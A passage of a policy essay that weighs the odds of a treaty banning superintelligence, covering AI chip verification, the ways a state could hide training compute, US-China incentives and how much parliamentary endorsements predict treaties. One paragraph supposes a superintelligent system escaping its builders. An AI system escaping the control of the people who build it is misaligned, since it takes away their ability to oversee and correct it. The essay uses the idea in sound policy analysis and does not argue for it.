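| A weapon of little use | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| A weak response to cheating | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| A decisive weapon | 1,000 | 50 | 95% |

A treaty can work despite poor detection if hardly anyone wants to cheat, as with a weapon of little use such as cloud seeding. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, worries about weak responses to violations. It argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If rivals expect this reluctance, detection does little to deter them.

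Slow projects are easier to deter than fast ones because others have more time to notice them. If others have a 30 percent chance of noticing a violation in any one year, they have a 66 percent chance of noticing it within three years and 76 percent within four. A battleship took years to build. A company can train an AI model in months, though building a large data centre takes longer.

### Military value, norms and public pressure

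*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) covers a much longer record, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to modern treaties. It argues that success depends on whether states want a limit and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising it seems. A limit is more workable if the rule is clear, states can follow it and check each other's compliance, and only a few of them have to agree.

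Military value matters most in this account, but it does not decide every case. Chemical weapons would at least force an enemy to fight in gas masks, yet most armies have refrained from using them. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this restraint to the suffering the weapons cause and the fear that an enemy would retaliate with them.

They judge success by whether states restrained themselves, which gives different results from counting stages. In 2022, before five of Russia's neighbours and near neighbours left the landmine treaty, they rated the ban "generally successful", although the United States, Russia and China had never joined. They called the naval limits "short lived", although all five leading naval powers had accepted them. They also found that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. If that is right, the Manchester Compact could restrain governments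 without being binding, provided each expected the others to respond to cheating.

The legal scholar Sean Watts, whose work Scharre and Lamberth summarise, gives public pressure more weight. One of his six criteria is a weapon's notoriety, which campaigns and public disapproval can increase and which may make the weapon easier to regulate. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof also considers public opinion a factor but calls it "far from decisive". Jeffrey Knopf gives public pressure the most weight of the three, crediting protest with helping to push American governments into arms talks.

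These views can be reconciled, because Knopf mainly explains why talks begin, while military value and verification have more to do with what the talks can produce. The weather convention fits both explanations, since Pell's campaign got the subject studied and the Pentagon's interests then shaped the American terms.

Domestic politics can also help in ways that no campaign controls. Jane Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. The missile treaty would fit this idea, since it followed Gorbachev's rise to power.

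### Limiting chips instead of software

Scharre and Lamberth point out that a simple ban on AI would be less clear than a ban on poison gas, because people disagree about what counts as AI. As with autonomous weapons, a government could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left. Most detailed proposals therefore limit the specialised chips that companies use to train and run advanced models.

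AI chips are unusually easy to trace from the factory because so few companies are involved in making them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and three companies make the high-speed memory they need. By contrast, more than 50 countries once made landmines.

The disadvantage is that the same chips also run medical research and office software. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma that governments want to limit a military technology without losing its civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers between the wars had a drastic solution available, which was to ban the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian or military. The ban would have been fairly easy to check, but the loss of civilian vehicles would have been far too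 great. Destroying every AI chip would be a similar solution.

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let existing models stay in use but stop companies from training much stronger ones. Since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do, the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

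| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban begins slightly below the number of operations that developers used for some strong models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as many operations as the ban's threshold. Companies could also modify a model that existed when the treaty took effect, but with no more than 10²³ operations.

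To prevent secret training, the draft also limits unmonitored chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to declared sites. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so cheating with a small group of chips would be slow.

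Inspectors at the declared sites would have to find out whether the chips were running an old model or training a new one. They could use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. They could also check training records by repeating part of the declared work and comparing the results. Power readings help reveal work missing from the records. If the meters indicate 100 units of computing and the records cover only 80, the operator would have to account for the other 20. If inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

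*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining six methods so that a cheating government would have to defeat them all. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments could start using these three quickly, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

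The hardware methods could show much more, but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of them. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop built-in chip controls that could withstand tampering by a rival state.

In the worked example, this engineering is meant to cut the cost of inspection from 30 to 2. A data centre may hold a company's most valuable model or a government's military secrets. A device that reported only whether anyone had broken the training limit would do for data centres what the sensor did for missile plants. Until such devices exist, Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. That makes the treaty easier for armed forces to accept, but makes a military data centre the obvious place to cheat.

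### How small a secret project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and asked which part would fail first. They think governments could track new chips from the factory and monitor those at declared sites, but that the weak point is finding chips already hidden.

The table combines their account of what outsiders could notice with the time each site would need to reach the level the draft treaty bans. The times are extrapolated from the estimate for 16 chips, on the optimistic assumption that large sites work just as efficiently.

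| Size of site (in H100s or equivalent) | What outsiders could notice | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A huge power supply that is hard to hide | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | About 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | About 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | About 4 months |
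| 16 | Nothing distinctive | About 2 years |

A state could therefore break the draft treaty's training limit with a single container. This would not give it superintelligence, since companies had already trained dozens of models past the limit by mid-2025, none of them superintelligent. The limit is set low to leave a margin of safety. A training run with a hundred times as many operations as the limit allows would take the container more than 30 years, but a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could finish it in about four months.

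Sites of that size are near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. The evidence is a single open study, in which an image classifier found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four that used less. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the study did not test concealment, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that about a million advanced chips worldwide are unaccounted for.

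A state would find it harder to hide AI training under the sea than in a mine. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could in principle train models on 100,000 H100s under the sea, but large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult there. A mine with its own power supply would be easier to run, and the builders could disguise the construction as ordinary mining.

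Better training methods make verification harder. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two thirds each year. If that continued, a model that needs a site with 100,000 H100s today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Inspectors would then be looking for a building that resembled a hospital. A single invention can also bring about two years' worth of this progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across several sites.

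For this reason, the draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the chip limits useful. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because a few researchers could work on a new method without visible infrastructure such as cooling towers, and a government that wanted their results would protect them.

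One of the draft's assumptions has also become outdated. In 2025 Scher and colleagues did not think that existing models could do much to advance AI research. They warned that it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new model than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. By November 2026 companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, as the AI Security Institute told Burnham. A treaty that left today's models running would therefore also have to require monitoring of what people used them for, which would mean looking into far more private activity.

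Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, if they had enough political will and some cooperation from the countries they were monitoring. That conclusion is reasonable for limits on very large training runs, but harder to accept for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because the training needed to break the ban might keep getting cheaper.

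### What the United States and China stand to lose

The United States has a large lead in computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and attributed about 1.1 million of them, or 5.5 percent, to China. The count is rough and could miss smuggled chips or those that Chinese companies rent abroad. But even if China also owned the 3.4 million chips that Epoch AI listed under smaller or unknown owners, its share would be about 22 percent.

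The United States has a shorter lead in AI models than in chips. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The two figures lead to different policies, because an official who looks at chips may think the United States can win a race, while one who looks at models may doubt that it can stay ahead for long.

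The United States' large lead over China in chips makes it difficult to find terms that suit both countries. An equal limit on training, as in the draft, would restrict the United States more, because it could no longer use most of its extra chips to build better models. Limits proportional to present capacity, like the naval ratios of 1922, would keep China far behind. Japan accepted those ratios, but it received a promise about Pacific bases in return.

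The draft offers China a comparable reward. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, whereas the United States now restricts exports of its best chips. But the United States would then give up its export controls as well as much of the benefit of its lead.

Governments can sign the same treaty for different reasons. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. Policymakers have often pursued more than one in the same treaty. An AI treaty could appeal to China as a way to avoid falling further behind and to the United States as a way to avoid a dangerous race. Both would still have to believe the treaty made them safer.

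The strongest reason to expect cooperation is that superintelligence might escape its own builders. A government that secretly builds a bomb can expect to control it, but it may not be confident of controlling a superintelligent system. To add this fear to the worked example, again with invented numbers, suppose that a government would gain 100 from a system it controlled and lose 200 from one that escaped. If it puts the risk of escape at 25 percent, its expected gain from cheating falls from 100 to 25, and a one-third chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it puts the risk at one in three, the expected gain is zero, and it has no reason to cheat even with no chance of detection.

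This only works if both governments take the risk seriously. A government that feels sure it can control superintelligence still expects to gain 100, whatever its rival believes. Fear can also lead a government to keep racing if it thinks its rival will build a dangerous system regardless, because holding back would lose it the race and do little to make it safer. Baker and colleagues report that lawmakers in both countries had already retreated from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. They add that a serious incident could change this quickly, as the Cuban missile crisis helped to do for nuclear talks.

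Sceptics think rivals would defect anyway. The National Institute for Public Policy argues that hostile governments do not limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. The table partly supports this, since no great power has joined the nuclear ban or agreed to a freeze. The best counterexample is the 1987 missile treaty, but it covered only one class of missile and left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of other nuclear weapons. A ban on superintelligence would require great powers to give up the whole capability, and one successful violation might be enough to defeat its purpose.

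Specialists also disagree about whether political willingness or verification methods should come first. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the two sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously work out how to enforce it. Scher and Thiergart think good verification methods could encourage governments to negotiate. The test-ban talks give some support to both views. The experts' work in 1958 gave governments something concrete to discuss, but there was no treaty until the Soviet government changed its position, and the treaty covered only the tests that were easiest to detect.

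An AI treaty could also begin with the sites that are easiest to find. Scher and colleagues describe a version in which governments first declare every data centre with more than 100,000 H100s and, a month later, those with more than 10,000. They warn that the delay would give states more time to hide their chips.

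## How much a non-binding endorsement predicts

All eight cases began with a request that drew attention at the time, which most parliamentary requests do not. Any estimate of how much an endorsement predicts therefore has to start with ordinary requests.

### How often ordinary requests lead anywhere

British MPs tabled 50,849 early day motions between 1989 and the 2019 election, according to the political scientist Holden Bates (2026). The average motion attracted 38.7 signatures, but the most common number was one. Philip Cowley, another political scientist, used the official database in The House's *The Professor Will See You Now* and found that only about 8 percent of motions had one or two signatures. Parliament's website wrongly states that most do. Cowley also found that 452 motions passed 200 signatures between 1989 and 2019, and that none had since.

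The number of early day motions tabled by MPs rose from 300 in the 1969–70 session to 1,601 in 1987–88, according to two Hansard answers from the same month in 1989. Extra signatures do not improve a motion's chances of being debated, according to UK Parliament. Nobody seems to know how often these debates happen. When an MP asked in 1989, the minister replied that finding out would cost too much. A missing signature also means little, because many MPs refuse to sign any of these motions. One of them, Tim Loughton, called the motions "past their sell-by date", The Political Quarterly reported.

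The early day motion with the most signatures in the British Parliament, 503 in the 2001–02 session, urged India and Pakistan to settle their differences peacefully and reduce the risk of nuclear war. The two countries signed agreements on missile-test warnings in 2005 and nuclear accidents in 2007, but there is no sign that the motion influenced either.

Private members' bills are easier to score because they either become law or do not. Of the 2,516 introduced between 2010 and 2024, 110 (4.4 percent) became law, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. Only 698 had a second reading debate scheduled. The Commons normally considers these bills on 13 Fridays a session, and an opponent can talk until time runs out unless supporters have 100 MPs to force a decision. More than half of the bills that passed second reading and got a committee date became law. Only five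 of the 110 successful bills came through the Ten Minute Rule, which Alex Sobel used for his superintelligence bill.

The 4.4 percent figure partly overstates backbenchers' influence, because ministers write some of these bills and hand them to friendly MPs. It also leaves out the influence of bills that fail but lead the government to legislate. In 2018, for example, one MP blocked a bill against "upskirting" (secretly taking photographs under someone's clothes), and the government then introduced its own.

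In 2023, the US Senate agreed to 274 of the 517 simple resolutions senators introduced, and the House agreed to 104 of 946, according to the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024). These totals include tributes and internal business, so the Senate's high rate is not a sign of influence. The Senate also normally takes up "sense of" resolutions by unanimous consent, the Congressional Research Service notes, so many pass without senators recording a position. A "sense of Congress" resolution takes the form of a concurrent resolution. Members introduced 105 concurrent resolutions that year, and at most six passed both chambers.

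The European Parliament's requests have the best follow-up data. Ridley (2021), in *The European Parliament as legislator*, cites a study of the Parliament's requests for legislation between January 2017 and May 2019. The European Commission replied to 66 percent of them, met the three-month deadline for 11 percent, and carried out what it had promised in 56 percent. What it promised could still fall well short of the request. According to *Parliament's right of initiative*, published by the European Parliament, MEPs complained that most of their formal legislative requests since 2011 had not led to an appropriate proposal by 2019.

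Vague wording makes a request easier to avoid. When MEPs asked for a law letting employees ignore work messages outside working hours, they accepted an amendment stressing the role of employers and unions to win over opponents. Ridley found that the Commission concentrated on that amendment in its reply and left the matter to employers and unions. The committee draft of the 2026 AI resolution would be similarly easy to avoid, because it calls only for further consideration of a convention.

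Bardou and Delreux, in *How the European Parliament Chooses Its Battles*, argue that resolutions on international agreements have the most influence early in the negotiations. There are no negotiations yet for the AI resolution to influence. None of these figures shows how often a parliament's request for a treaty leads to one, and there seems to be no published count.

### Five shorter cases

On 17 May 1966, the US Senate voted 84 to 0 for a resolution by Senator John Pastore that commended President Lyndon Johnson's efforts to negotiate limits on the spread of nuclear weapons and supported further efforts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. But the American and Soviet governments had both presented draft treaties in 1965, so the Senate was endorsing talks that had already begun. The vote may have helped officials who preferred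 a treaty to a rival plan for sharing nuclear weapons with NATO allies, including West Germany.

The US Senate voted 80 to 2 on 5 June 1987 for a strong international agreement to cut the chemicals that destroy ozone. American negotiators had been seeking one since the previous year, but parts of the Reagan administration were trying to weaken their position. The vote therefore came at a useful moment, though the chemical company DuPont had already accepted the case for international limits. Reagan sided with the negotiators later that month. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September, and it took effect at the start of 1989.

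On 16 November 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed two measures on Antarctica. One banned Americans from mining there and asked the State Department to seek an international ban, and the other called for immediate talks on protecting the continent. Talks opened in Chile three days later, and in October 1991 the parties signed a protocol that banned mining. Australia and France deserve more of the credit, because in 1989 they had refused to join an earlier agreement that would have allowed regulated mining. The American government resisted a permanent ban until the final text made the ban easier to lift or leave after 50 years. The protocol entered into force in 1998. Nobody was mining in Antarctica, so governments gave up little at the time by banning it.

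**Human cloning, 2000 to 2005.** Almost every government opposed cloning to produce a baby. In September 2000 the European Parliament called for a United Nations ban on human cloning at every stage of development, by 237 votes to 230. The next year, France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning. The United States and others insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which Britain and several other countries wanted to allow. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question. In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead of a treaty, with 34 countries voting against it. The Council of Europe already had a binding ban on reproductive cloning, but it applied only to countries that joined the ban.

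The cloning case is the closest of the five to the campaign against superintelligence in one respect. Nearly everyone agreed that the worst outcome should be banned, but the talks failed over how much earlier research to ban with it.

**Climate change, 1997.** On 25 July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a West Virginia Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican. The Senate opposed signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries also took on specific commitments in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, set no emissions limits for China or India. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush cited the Senate vote when he rejected the protocol in March 2001. It entered into force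 in 2005 without the United States.

### Remembered requests and forgotten ones

Three of the five short cases ended in treaties that bound great powers, a far better record than legislators' requests have in general. Such a gap can arise when historians write about a larger share of the successes than of the failures. Suppose parliaments make 1,000 requests for treaties, 20 succeed, and historians write about 18 of the successes and 18 of the 980 failures. A reader of those 36 cases would conclude that half of all requests succeed, when the true figure is 2 percent.

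Legislators also tend to endorse things that are already likely to happen. The Pastore resolution praised talks that were under way, and in 1963 Dodd and Humphrey asked for a test ban the executive had already offered. Such an endorsement can help predict a treaty without having helped cause it. Forecasters can still use it, but campaigners can't rely on it to decide whether to spend money on collecting more endorsements.

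The number of AI resolutions could also grow without more chambers being ready to ratify a treaty. Hoerner (2015) found that national parliaments pass more resolutions on the EU where Eurosceptic parties are strong, and that a parliament's formal powers have little effect on the number. A rise in AI resolutions could likewise mean that campaigners have found a few determined legislators.

### Why a refusal tells more than a request

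A treaty that binds the great powers depends on many separate decisions. A legislative chamber that calls for such a treaty controls few of them, but a chamber that votes on ratification can block the treaty alone. The Byrd-Hagel resolution received 95 votes in the Senate, far more than the 34 needed to block a treaty. To win ratification, Clinton would have had to change most senators' minds or change the treaty.

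The resolution was also specific. Anyone could read the Kyoto Protocol and see that it set no new emission limits for developing countries. A senator who has promised to reject a particular term has less room to change position than one who has voted for "an agreement on AI".

In *Soft Law*, Gersen and Posner (2008) argue that congressional resolutions affect behaviour because they show what Congress intends, including the binding laws it may pass later. By that reasoning, a non-binding statement is most informative when the chamber issuing it has the power to carry it out. An early day motion against a treaty would be much less informative than a Senate resolution against it.

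Refusals can be temporary. The House of Representatives rejected every disarmament proposal in April 1921 but adopted Borah's proposal two months later, once Harding had dropped his objections. The Senate's objections to Kyoto lasted because the protocol's terms did not change.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 treaty campaigns, 50 will succeed, so the starting probability, or prior, is 5 percent. Parliaments endorse 80 percent of the campaigns that will succeed and 40 percent of those that will fail. They therefore endorse 40 campaigns that succeed and 380 that fail, so an endorsed campaign has a 40 in 420 chance of success, or about 9.5 percent.

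Now suppose that a great power's executive adopts the aim of half the endorsed campaigns that will succeed, but only a tenth of those that will fail. This leaves 20 successes and 38 failures, and the probability rises to about 34 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (how often the sign comes before success ÷ how often it comes before failure)

The odds start at 1 to 19. The endorsement doubles them to 2 to 19, and adoption by the executive then multiplies them by five, which gives 10 to 19. In the table, only one input changes at a time.

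| Change to the example | Probability after endorsement | Probability after adoption as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 34% |
| Prior of 1 percent | 2% | 9% |
| Prior of 20 percent | 33% | 71% |
| Parliaments endorse 70 percent of failures | 6% | 23% |
| Parliaments endorse 20 percent of failures | 17% | 51% |
| Adoption is only twice as likely before success | 9.5% | 17% |

A letter from individual members probably belongs near the fourth row, because almost any organised campaign can collect some names. A recorded vote on a draft treaty, such as Pell's on weather weapons, is closer to the fifth row. The prior is the hardest input to choose. A prior of 5% may be too high for a superintelligence ban that binds both the United States and China, given that fewer than one in twenty private members' bills become law in a single country.

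The same method works for refusals. If a great power's legislature votes to rule out a treaty's central terms before 2 percent of successful attempts and 20 percent of failed ones, such a vote lowers a 5 percent chance of success to about 0.5 percent.

Treating related endorsements as independent counts the same evidence more than once. If five endorsements were independent and each doubled the odds, they would raise a 5 percent chance to 63 percent. But many of the recent AI endorsements came from one organisation's campaigns or followed the same security incidents, so together they raise the chance by much less. The same caution applies if a government adopts an aim because of the incident that prompted its parliament's endorsement.

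On these invented numbers, the estimate for the campaign to ban superintelligence would be closer to 9.5 percent than to 34 percent. Britain has taken up only a milder version of the request, and neither the American nor the Chinese executive has adopted the ban.

### The evaluation of ControlAI's outreach

In May 2026, two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, published an evaluation of ControlAI's British campaign. The two, one of whom writes as lgonza, compared it with eight other British campaigns by how quickly each had recruited supporters, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with.

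ControlAI started with no contacts and had about three staff working on British legislators. By 5 May, after 16 months, it had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before meeting its staff then signed. In March, Sobel and other MPs had proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered it.

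| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 members of the British and devolved legislatures | 16 months |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 signatures on an early day motion | 3.5 years, including passage of the law |

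According to the evaluation, ControlAI was the fastest or among the fastest of the comparable campaigns at recruiting legislators, and had fewer resources and advantages than any of the others. Its ranking for speed depends on which legislators are counted. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures. The other 93 sat in Westminster, a rate of just under six a month, and only about half of them were MPs. The People's Pledge recruited about seven MPs a month, though it had well-known backers and the public already favoured a referendum.

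The authors' declared conflict of interest is another reason for caution. ControlAI staff helped to found their group, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The 48.5 percent figure also covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more sympathetic than those who did not. Finally, the authors rate ControlAI's request as demanding, although its statement asks the government to keep an existing promise to regulate.

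A larger problem is that recruitment speed is weak evidence of policy success. The evaluation's table lists a resulting law for only one of the eight comparison campaigns, the Big Ask, which preceded the Climate Change Act of 2008. Around 200,000 people also wrote to their MPs as part of that campaign, and its coalition had more than 100 organisations. Zero Hour had nearly twice as many supporters as ControlAI, but the table lists no law for it. The authors acknowledge that it remains to be seen whether ControlAI's support will turn into policy, yet they call further funding one of the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction from AI. Their figures cannot establish that without evidence that signatures change what governments do.

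The evaluation's data on ministers may be more useful for forecasting. Government records show at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The authors warn that these figures are not directly comparable, because ControlAI mainly approaches backbenchers. The figures still show that the campaign had little direct contact with the people who would have to adopt its request.

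### Signs that would change the estimate

A development should change a forecast only if it occurs more often, or less often, before success than before failure. Another hundred signatures from the same legislatures should change the forecast little, because campaigns that fail can collect them too. The developments below would be more informative.

| Development | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
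|---|---|---|
| The American or Chinese executive proposes binding limits on training advanced AI | Large rise | No treaty can bind both countries unless both executives agree |
| States agree to negotiate a binding text by a fixed date | Large rise | It would settle the legal status that the autonomous weapons mandate left open |
| At least 67 US senators vote for a specific draft treaty | Moderate to large rise | The number would be enough for consent, and the senators would have seen the terms |
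| Rival governments test inspections at a working data centre | Moderate rise | The test would show whether inspectors can check compliance without learning too much |
| G20 leaders adopt voluntary standards on human control | Small rise | Governments could build on them, or treat them as a substitute for a treaty |
| The US Senate rules out foreign inspections of American data centres | Large fall | A verified treaty would probably need them |
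| Developers learn to train dangerous models on a few hundred chips | Large fall | Outsiders would struggle to find the sites |

Internal records like those on Pell's resolution would help too, if governments ever publish them.

The absence of these developments would also be informative. The Washington naval conference opened about six months after the Senate voted for Borah's amendment, and the first talks on weather weapons began 16 months after it voted for Pell's resolution. To continue the illustration, suppose that formal negotiations begin within two years for 70 percent of the endorsed campaigns that will succeed and only 5 percent of those that will fail. If two years passed without negotiations, the probability of success would fall from 9.5 percent to about 3 percent.
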